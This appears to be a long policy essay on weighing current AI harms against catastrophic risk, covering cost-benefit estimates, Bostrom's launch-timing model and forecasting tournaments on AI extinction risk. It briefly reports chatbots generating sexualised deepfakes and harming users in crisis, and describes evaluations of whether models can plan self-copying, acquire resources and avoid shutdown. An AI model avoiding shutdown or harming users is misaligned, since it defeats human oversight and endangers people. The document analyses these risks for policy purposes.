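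A selfish motive also doesn't make a warning false. Insurers profit from people's fear of fire, but fires still happen. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect that Altman, Amodei and Musk may have selfish reasons for backing calls to slow AI down, but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

The power argument would be weaker if lobbying records showed companies fighting catastrophe rules as hard as they fight discrimination rules, or if catastrophe laws also made companies pay for present harms. Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that many rules serve both purposes. For example, requiring companies to attack their own models before release can expose both toxic output and dangerous information. Internal documents showing that executives privately dismissed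 the dangers they described in public would strengthen the case against those executives, but would not show whether their warnings draw attention or money away from current harms.

### How large current harms are

The best figures on wrongful automated decisions come from benefit systems, because agencies keep records and courts can demand them. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme spread people's annual income evenly over the year and treated any mismatch with their fortnightly reports as a debt. In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In Michigan, officials reviewed 22,427 automated findings of unemployment fraud and concluded that 93% of the cases involved no fraud. Both systems were far simpler than modern AI and the cases are years old, so they show how much harm automated decisions can do but not how often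 today's systems fail.

By January 2025, The Washington Post had found at least eight Americans whom police wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition match. This count is only a minimum, because reporters can find such a case only if somebody discloses that the police used the software. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases without knowing how many searches led to arrests.

Researchers have counted sexual deepfakes in several ways, which measure different things:

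- **Victims.** In February 2026 UNICEF reported that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had experienced someone turning their images into sexual deepfakes in the past year. Researchers scaled this up from what children disclosed in surveys. Children who did not know about the images, or did not want to talk about them, are missing.
- **Images.** The Center for Countering Digital Hate examined a sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that the chatbot Grok posted on X over 11 days around New Year 2026. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised. One person may appear in many images, so this is not a count of victims.
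- **Confirmed reports.** The Internet Watch Foundation found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. The rise is too large to dismiss, but the total depends on where analysts look and what the public reports.

Chatbot figures are even harder to interpret. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania (the two groups may overlap). With about 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. But many would have been in crisis anyway, and some may have received useful help.

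Evidence about deaths comes mainly from individual cases. In November 2025, seven lawsuits accused OpenAI of harming users, four of whom had died by suicide. Lawsuits can reveal what a chatbot told someone, but not its effect on all users. About 720,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At the same rate, there would be about 70,000 suicides a year among 800 million ChatGPT users even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised or lowered that number by 1%, there would be about 700 more or fewer deaths a year, a change that lawsuits could not detect.

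Evidence about young workers is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in the total number employed. In November 2026 Statistics Canada reported no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that factors other than AI contributed.

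These results can all be true. Employers may hire fewer beginners without dismissing anyone, and young people who miss one job may find another. The 19% gap therefore does not mean that AI has put 19% of these workers out of work. To measure the harm, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and compare their earnings with those of similar people in less exposed fields.

### Why incident databases give no rate

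Incident databases gather reports of harm from many kinds of AI. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news stories, is the best known. Stanford University's AI Index used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. These databases can prove that a type of harm occurs, show how it came about and give early warning of new types.

A count of reported incidents cannot show how common AI harms are. Calculating a rate requires a complete count of harms and the number of times people used the systems, and neither is available. Journalists notice a fatal crash more readily than a wrongly refused loan, and the person refused may never learn that software was involved. Harm is also easier to miss in countries with few reporters or in languages the editors do not read. If people used AI twice as much in 2024 as in 2023, a 56% rise in reported incidents would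 mean fewer reported incidents per use. If journalists became more interested in AI, reported incidents may have risen even though the true number did not.

The entries also differ enormously in scale. One may record a single wrongful arrest, and another a benefit scheme that harms hundreds of thousands of people. The number of incidents is therefore a poor measure of total harm, and an even poorer basis for comparison with a catastrophe that has not happened.

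### Putting current harms into the same calculation

A regulator can use the same formula for current harms as for catastrophes, but must also estimate how much of each harm the AI caused, and the evidence is uneven.

| Harm | People affected | Part caused by the system | Severity | Effect of a policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Known from records | Clear | Money known, distress less so | Ending the scheme stops new debts |
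| Arrests after facial recognition | Only a minimum | Police also had a choice | Lost liberty measurable, lasting effects less so | Could compare places with different rules |
| Sexual deepfakes | Survey estimates | Usually clear | Hard to measure | Mostly unknown |
| Chatbot crises | One company's estimate | Unknown | Can be fatal | Companies could run trials of safeguards |
| Young workers' jobs | Disputed | Disputed | Lost earnings measurable | Mostly unknown |

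The regulator also needs a common unit. Health economists often use a year of life in full health, and count a year in poor health as a fraction of one. Suppose each of Robodebt's 433,000 victims lost the equivalent of 1% of a healthy year through worry and lost income. The total would be 4,330 healthy years, which is equal to about 108 early deaths if each takes away 40 healthy years. A policy certain to prevent one such scheme would then do as much good for people now alive as cutting the chance of human extinction by about 1.35 in 100 million. If each victim lost 10% of a healthy year, the equivalent cut in extinction risk would be ten times larger.

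Narrowing that range does not require forecasting superintelligence. Researchers could ask a random sample of victims about their health and finances, and compare them with similar people whom the scheme never pursued. Police forces could record every facial recognition search and its outcome. Chatbot companies could introduce a safeguard for randomly chosen users first and give independent researchers the results. These studies would show how much a regulator gives up by spending its money on preventing a catastrophe, though not how likely a catastrophe is.

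Some harms are hard to measure this way. A woman whose colleagues pass around a fake nude of her may lose no income and need no doctor, and she may never find out. Researchers could survey people on how much healthy life they would give up to avoid this, and a utilitarian could add the answer to the total. Loi and colleagues would object. They hold that a large enough benefit elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights, and that the moral worth of persons is not a quantity to add up.

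A regulator who agrees with them can still count violations and compare ways of preventing them. AlgorithmWatch itself develops assessments that compare risks to fundamental rights and state the limits of such comparisons. The regulator could first rule out any policy that leaves serious violations without a remedy, then choose among the rest by expected benefit. The money left for preventing catastrophe would depend on which rights counted as basic and what protecting them cost.

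## What follows if only people alive today count

Governments may have good reason to spend far more on preventing catastrophe even if future generations count for nothing, because a catastrophe would kill people who are alive now. This is a third position in the dispute. Shulman and Thornley defend it in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* using cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's costs with the money value of its benefits, including lives saved. US agencies already use this method for road safety and pollution rules.

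Counting only people alive today does not always favour caution, though. Nick Bostrom has calculated that they could gain on average from building superintelligence soon, even if there were a high risk that it would kill them all.

### The $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent and constant over time, the combined risk is about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

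They propose a ten-year package for the US government that they expect to cost less than $400 billion. The items they price total $319.6 billion.

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Biodefence, such as prototype vaccines and protective equipment | $176.4 billion |
| A network that monitors water and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
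| Measures against nuclear war | Up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | Up to $10 billion |

The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The package lowers the decade's risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000.
2. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so a catastrophe would kill each American with a probability of at least 5/9. Each American's risk of death therefore falls by about 0.055 points.
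3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. If the government pays at once and the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion.
6. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth about $517 billion.

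Both final figures exceed $400 billion. The 7% discount rate partly allows for pure time preference, and a much lower rate of pure time preference would defeat strong longtermism. A person can therefore care much less about later benefits and still accept this argument.

Shulman and Thornley chose these inputs to be cautious. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the effect than 0.1. With that estimate, a 3% discount rate and the department's main value of $11.8 million per life, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

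### How far the numbers could fall

On the cautious inputs, the package must cut the risk by about 0.062 percentage points to break even (0.1 × 400/646). If only Americans now alive count, it must cut the risk by 0.077 points. The assumed cut of 0.1 points is not far above either figure.

That assumption is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like this one that differ only in what people are unsure about. They find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. How plausible that is depends on how large the risk is without the package. If the risk is 1.85% a decade, the package has to remove about 3% of that risk to break even. If the risk is a tenth of that, the package has to remove a third of it. If the risk is below 0.062%, even a package that removed all of it would not break even.

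The result also depends on the value put on a life. At $100,000 for each year in full health, the package is worth $412 billion, barely more than it costs. At $50,000, a common benchmark in US medicine, the package as a whole is worth less than it costs, although the two authors believe that many of its parts would still be worth their cost.

AI accounts for only about 3% of the itemised cost, so judging the package mostly means judging pandemic policy. The pandemic measures are also better supported by evidence. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. Nobody can make the same calculation for AI, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes.

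Judged separately with the same values, the $10 billion of AI spending pays for itself if it cuts the decade's risk by about 0.00155 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. If only Americans now alive count, it has to cut the risk by 1 in 52,000. If Ord is right that AI carries a risk of about 1% a decade, the spending has to remove about 0.15% of that risk. If the risk is 100 times lower, it has to remove about 15%. Basic safety spending can therefore be worthwhile at much lower estimates of the risk than the whole package can. It would still fail the test if it achieved nothing, or if safety research helped companies build dangerous systems sooner.

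As a rough check, Greaves and MacAskill's guess about AI spending implies that $10 billion would lower the coming century's risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. If that catastrophe would kill everyone and the whole reduction came within this decade, the reduction would be worth about $117 billion to Americans. If only a tenth of it came this decade, that tenth would be worth about $12 billion, slightly more than the $10 billion spent.

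### Why passing the test is not enough

A policy passes a cost-benefit test when its benefits exceed its costs, but another policy may do more good with the same money. A government that can raise more money should fund every policy that passes, including both safety research and audits of automated decisions, while a regulator with a fixed budget has to compare how much good each policy would do for the money.

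Suppose a $50 million audit programme has an even chance of preventing another scheme like Robodebt. If that scheme would have cost its victims 4,330 healthy years of life, and each year is worth $100,000, the programme returns about $4.30 per dollar. At the same value per year, the catastrophe package returns $1.03 per dollar if it cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points and $5.15 if it cuts it by 0.5. Audits are the better buy in the first case and the package in the second. This comparison counts only people alive today, so better evidence about what each programme achieves could settle it.

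The comparison changes again if all living people count equally, whatever their nationality. Cutting the risk of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, so they come first as long as people still need them. For AI safety to match them, $10 billion would have to cut the risk by 0.05 percentage points, about 32 times the reduction that the cost-benefit test requires.

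### Spending a share of national income

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, arrives at a far larger budget for reducing AI risk, also without counting future generations. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the standard US value of about $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. He also notes that Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to limit a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

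His model weighs what people give up by spending less on themselves against the risk that safety spending removes. In the main case, AI poses a one-time 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

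| Change to the main case | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

In this model, adding a future generation as large as today's population nearly doubles the answer, and halving the estimated risk roughly halves it. A factual error about the risk can therefore change the answer about as much as a modest concern for the future does.

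The best amount of safety spending can also be zero. In the main case, by Jones's approximation, the first dollar spent does about three dollars' worth of good. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would do about 30 cents' worth, and people would do better to keep the money. When he ran the model 10 million times with different inputs, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in 33.1% of runs.

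Gilson (2026) reports that Jones recommends spending at least 1% of US GDP to reduce AI risk, or more than $310 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for AI over a decade, or about $1 billion a year. Jones's budget is about 300 times larger, even though neither budget depends on future generations. Shulman and Thornley added up the cost of particular measures, while Jones assumed a smooth relation between spending and risk and did not list what the money would buy. Evidence on how the benefits of safety research change as budgets grow would help decide between them.

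### Does longtermism ask for too much?

Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should want governments to follow cost-benefit analysis too. They argue that the best-known longtermist argument justifies policies so extreme that voters would remove a government that adopted them. If losing all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, almost any sacrifice today is worth making for a tiny reduction in the risk. A government that accepted this might pay scientists large salaries not to work on slightly risky technologies, build underground colonies whose residents never see the outside world, and cut pensions and medical care to fund these projects.

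Ord disagrees, pointing out that believing people matter equally wherever they are born does not commit anyone to unlimited sacrifice for foreigners. He sees no reason why believing they matter equally whenever they live should be different. A longtermist can accept limits on what a state may force people to give up. Some reasons to prevent extinction, such as a duty not to break a chain of some 10,000 generations, also do not depend on the number of future lives. Ord's own proposal is modest. He thinks the world should spend at least 100 times as much as it does on existential risks, and perhaps 1% of its output in the long run.

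One of the paper's coauthors replied that such arguments give a government no way to decide how much a project must reduce risk, per billion dollars, to deserve funding. Cost-benefit analysis does supply a threshold. Ord's answer shows that longtermists can stop short of extreme policies, but they do so by relying on a separate principle about sacrifice, and he doesn't say exactly where it sets the limit.

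Shulman and Thornley also claim that a cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk almost as much as a strong longtermist one, because the most promising projects pass a cost-benefit test anyway and each project leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of ending civilisation, for an overall risk of 1%. Halving either chance reduces the overall risk by half a percentage point, and then halving the other reduces it by only another quarter of a point. This example shows why extra spending achieves less and less, but not how quickly the returns fall.

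Shulman and Thornley admit that refuges, well-supplied shelters from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, are an exception. A refuge does badly in an ordinary cost-benefit test because it would save hardly anyone now alive, though it could save the whole future. They propose counting what living people would pay for refuges because of their moral commitments. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

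Nobody knows whether people alive today are willing to pay to protect humanity's long-term future. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted respondents to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. But respondents didn't have to weigh these opinions against their own money, so a survey that asked them to choose between a tax cut and refuges for surviving a catastrophe would be more informative.

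### When the same restriction favours speed

Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste" supplied one of the main arguments for putting safety ahead of speed. The forum essay *Why I Reject the Longtermist Argument Against Accelerating* traces the idea that AI needs a different kind of analysis from housing or medicine to "Astronomical Waste". *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes the narrow person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist, and reaches a very different result.

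About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die eventually. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. He puts average remaining life at 40 years. A successful superintelligence might cure ageing and hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise remaining life to about 1,400 years. If launching it now carries a risk *x* of killing everyone at once, launching gives people more years on average than never launching when:

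**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

That is true for any risk below about 97%. If success raised remaining life to only 60 years, the limit would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the limit would be 67%. The result therefore depends heavily on what superintelligence could do for medicine, which nobody can yet test.

The highest acceptable risk also depends on pure time preference. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today and 40 expected years are worth about 18, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%.

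### How long to wait

Bostrom also asks how long it would be worth delaying launch to make systems safer. In his model, 2.5% of people die each year before launch, which corresponds to a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, and safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year.

Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 5% a year. The first year of work lowers it by 2.5 points. Meanwhile 2.5% of people die, half of whom would have survived a launch, so the delay costs about 1.25 points. Waiting is worth it. As the risk falls, each year of work removes less, and each year of delay costs more because more of the people who die would have survived. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to:

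**(d − s) ÷ (d + r)**

Here *d* is the yearly death rate before launch, *s* the rate after a successful launch, and *r* the rate of safety progress. In the example this is (0.025 − 0.0007) ÷ (0.025 + 0.0513), or about 32%, and the risk takes about 8.8 years to fall that far. The same formula gives these waits for other cases:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
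|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 0.6 years |
| 20% | Launch now | Launch now | 0.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 18.0 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. Waiting achieves little if safety improves very slowly, and a short wait is enough if it improves very quickly.

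Discounting can lengthen or shorten the wait. In the 50% example, a rate of 3% a year lengthens it from 8.8 to 15.3 years, because the centuries of extra life count for less while an early death still counts almost fully. But if life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, the same rate shortens the wait from 8.5 to 5.7 years, because people who discount the future want the better life sooner.

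The model probably overestimates how many people would die during short delays. Its death rate of 2.5% a year would mean 200 million deaths a year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 62 million a year, or 0.78%. Using 0.78% in the formula lengthens the wait from 8.8 years to about 28. That is too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. On Bostrom's other assumptions, the right figure is therefore between 8.8 and 28 years.

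Counting future people changes the answer far more. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger of using superintelligence against other existential threats that it could help prevent. That approach leaves out ordinary deaths, so the danger of waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year, and the launch risk again starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is after about 64 years, when the launch risk is down to 2%. At Bostrom's death rate, about four-fifths of the people alive today would be dead by then.

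A policy that counts only people alive today would therefore accept a 32% risk of killing everyone, while a longtermist policy would accept 2%. Shulman and Thornley's claim that the two kinds of policy offer nearly the same protection may be true of budgets, but in this case it does not hold for launch dates.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety progress can speed up once developers have a finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before using it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lets test results determine the launch date, so repeated failures lengthen the wait. He warns that a badly run pause could push the work underground or into the military.

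### Objections to the timing argument

The mathematician Olle Häggström, a longtime admirer of Bostrom's work, was dismayed by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out most of what people care about. He wants humanity to continue after his death, and a calculation that counts only his own remaining years ignores that wish. He also thinks that if someone offered ordinary people a 1,000-year life in exchange for a 20% or even a 1% chance of everyone dying, most would find the offer absurd.

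This objection rests on the preferences of people alive today, which Shulman and Thornley would count through willingness to pay, so it applies even if possible future people have no moral weight. Even mild concern for the future has a large effect. One forum critic rebuilt the timing model to assume that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, this assumption extends the wait from about 9 years to about 22 and lowers the risk at launch from 32% to 16%.

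Bostrom argues that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. Critics pointed to climate policy and nuclear waste storage, where governments plan decades or centuries ahead. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on these than on amenities for the present population, and leave large debts to their successors. But a state can put its current citizens first without being indifferent to human extinction. Pollsters could ask people directly what risk they would accept for how many extra years of life.

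Häggström's other main complaint is that the paper does not discuss consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Calculating average life expectancy cannot resolve this complaint, because even if a gamble is good for people on average, others may have no right to take it on their behalf.

Another critic pointed out that the simple model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people. Almost everyone would call it monstrous to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when average life expectancy rises, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, and that such killing would leave people with very unequal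 lives.

Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so giving priority to the worst-off shortens the best delay. That would be a problem for anyone who puts the worst-off first and also wants AI to slow down, but the model assumes that everyone gets the longer life. If only a tenth of people did, average remaining life would still rise to 176 years, and launching would beat never launching at any risk below 77%, even though the other nine-tenths would bear the risk and gain nothing. Evidence on how quickly poor countries get new medicines would help show how realistic it is to assume that everyone would benefit.

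Several critics asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live much longer. Bostrom agrees that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, since fewer people would die in the meantime, but notes that progress has been slow. If narrower AI systems began to produce treatments for ageing, people who count only the living would have a strong reason to delay superintelligence.

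Häggström fears that politicians or AI executives will use the paper to justify racing ahead. He accuses Bostrom of preparing a retreat in advance, so that if anyone objects to the conclusion, Bostrom can say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom does say something close to this. He would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but he thinks it is worth examining separately because it may be part of a more complex view that is correct. He notes that his earlier papers did the same for the impersonal view, on which the loss of good future lives is itself bad. He also states that the paper's analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

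### Which decisions depend on future people

Whether future people count makes a large difference to some decisions and very little to others.

| Decision | If only people now alive count | If future people count heavily | How much their weight matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend $10 billion on AI safety over a decade | Worth it if it cuts the risk by more than about 1 in 65,000 | Worth it for a much smaller cut | Little, unless the effect is tiny |
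| Spend 1% of GDP a year on AI safety | Depends on what the money achieves | Also depends on this, but less has to be achieved | Somewhat |
| Pause briefly to test a finished system | Often worth it | Worth it | Little |
| Delay superintelligence for many decades | Rarely worth it | Can be worth it if safety keeps improving | A great deal |
| Build refuges | Only as far as living people will pay | Worth it | A great deal |
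| Move money from nuclear risks to AI and pandemics | Probably not | Probably | A good deal |

The table includes nuclear war because Ord puts the chance of a full-scale war this century at 5%, but the chance that nuclear war permanently ruins humanity's prospects at only 0.1%. Preventing one would therefore be very effective at saving living people but less so at protecting the distant future.

Testing frontier models before release is a relatively cheap safety measure. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a $100 million US testing programme would be worth its cost if it cut the decade's risk of a global catastrophe by 1 in 6.5 million. Someone who gives future people no weight could therefore support it. Nobody could observe so small an effect directly, so the case would have to rest on estimates of how likely a catastrophe is and on evidence that tests find dangerous faults which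 developers then fix.

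## How likely an AI catastrophe is, and whether evidence can bring forecasts together

Many of the calculations so far depend on the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, and careful forecasters disagree about that chance by a factor of more than a hundred. The most thorough attempt to find out why comes from the Forecasting Research Institute.

In 2022 the institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people, some of them experts on particular threats to humanity and others "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's forecasts much, even though participants had four months of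 discussion and an incentive to share their best arguments.

Some readers suspected the superforecasters had not had time to absorb the case for worrying about AI, so the institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people, more time and a single subject.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this second project, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the paper in 2025. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would change their minds. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many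 of them.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, summarised that person's view and looked for cruxes. Between calls, they argued on an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. Eight weeks later, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Even this small convergence had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

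The study counted an outcome as an existential catastrophe only if humanity went extinct or if a collapse kept it tiny or destitute for a million years. This definition is narrower than Bostrom's and leaves out a permanent AI-backed dictatorship. One concerned participant cut a forecast from 65% to 55% because an AI takeover that people survive had come to seem more likely, so the drop offers little reassurance about AI risk.

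In a survey at the end, each side could state the other's arguments much as the other side would have, so misunderstanding does not explain the stalemate well. The sceptics thought that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard, and that people would respond to early signs of danger. The concerned group thought that survival would require many things to go right, that nobody knows how to give a very capable AI safe goals, and that competition would make companies careless.

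The groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered a longer period and a wider range of harms, including extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Chance of severe harm from AI | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

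(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not add up exactly.) Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics. Much of the disagreement is about timing, since the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

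The two groups disagree about more than timing. The concerned group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the sceptics gave 1%. The sceptics doubted both that AI would kill on that scale this century and that it would kill the last survivors.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose these sceptics for their forecasts, not for wanting to put current harms first, so they should not be confused with the present-focused camp. Several described themselves as worried about AI. One told the organisers, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that governments should respond to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity just as they would to a 25% chance. People with different estimates can agree on a policy if both estimates are high enough to justify it. An estimate of 1% is more likely to be high enough than the sceptics'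 median of 0.12% or the lowest final forecast of 0.0001%.

### How to value a crux

A good crux must be informative whichever way it turns out, and the surprising answer must be reasonably likely. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for events that might happen by 2030, and turned the most promising into precise questions. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and what the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated the risk if the event did not happen, using the rule that today's forecast must equal the probability-weighted average of the possible later ones.

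Take a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25%. An event with a 20% chance would lower this person's forecast to 6.2%. If the event does not happen, the forecast must rise to 29.7%, because:

**0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%**

The study then measures how far each later forecast is from today's. When a forecast moves from *p* to *q*, the distance is:

**q × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))**

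The fall to 6.2% is a distance of 0.123 and the rise to 29.7% a distance of 0.0057. The value of the crux is the average of these distances weighted by their probabilities, which is 0.029. On the same scale, learning for certain whether a catastrophe was coming would be worth 0.562, so the crux is worth about 5% as much. One of its answers would cut the forecast by three-quarters, but the participant has a four-in-five chance of getting the other answer and learning little.

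This result was typical for a participant's own best question. The median was 5.3% of an oracle in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

The averaging rule also limits how much anyone can expect to change their mind. A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% forecast already contributes the full 0.1% to the average. A low forecast is therefore partly a prediction that no alarming evidence will turn up.

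To bring two people together, a question has to shrink the gap between them. The best one asked whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could do three things: plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. For one typical pair, whom the study calls Blake and Yael, the forecasts were:

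| | Chance of this finding | Risk of catastrophe now | If evaluators find it | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Rosenberg and colleagues expect that learning whether evaluators find the abilities would close 5.35% of the disagreement between Yael and Blake, or about one percentage point of a 22.7-point gap. Most of this effect would come from evaluators not finding the abilities, which would make Yael less worried. If evaluators do find them, Yael's forecast would rise far more than Blake's, and the gap would widen to about 30 points.

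If evaluators found these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, while the median concerned participant's would stay at 25%. The gap in percentage points would hardly change, from 24.9 to 24, but the concerned estimate would fall from 250 times the sceptical one to 25 times. This matters to a regulator because a tenfold rise in the sceptics' estimate could easily change which policies they think are worth paying for.

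Apart from this question, the two groups mostly wanted different evidence. Sceptics would learn most from other superforecasters becoming worried, from progress in lethal technologies, or from an AI deliberately swaying an election. The concerned group would learn most from a change of mind among leading safety researchers, or from a war between major powers. If three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change. On average, though, learning whether the researchers had done so would push the groups further apart.

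All these numbers are fragile because they come from only 22 participants, who were forecasting how they would react to events they had never seen. After about ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median forecast was that two escalating AI disasters by 2030 would raise the risk to 37%. After about an hour on the same question, their median was 17%, which was below their original estimate of the risk. Early disasters might raise the forecast by showing that AI is dangerous, or lower it by frightening governments into acting in time. Concerned participants expected new AI policies to affect their forecasts very little, yet some of them lowered their forecasts during the project because of political news.

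### What the first scores show

By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions from its 2022 tournament, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

| Outcome | Probability from experts | From superforecasters |
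|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

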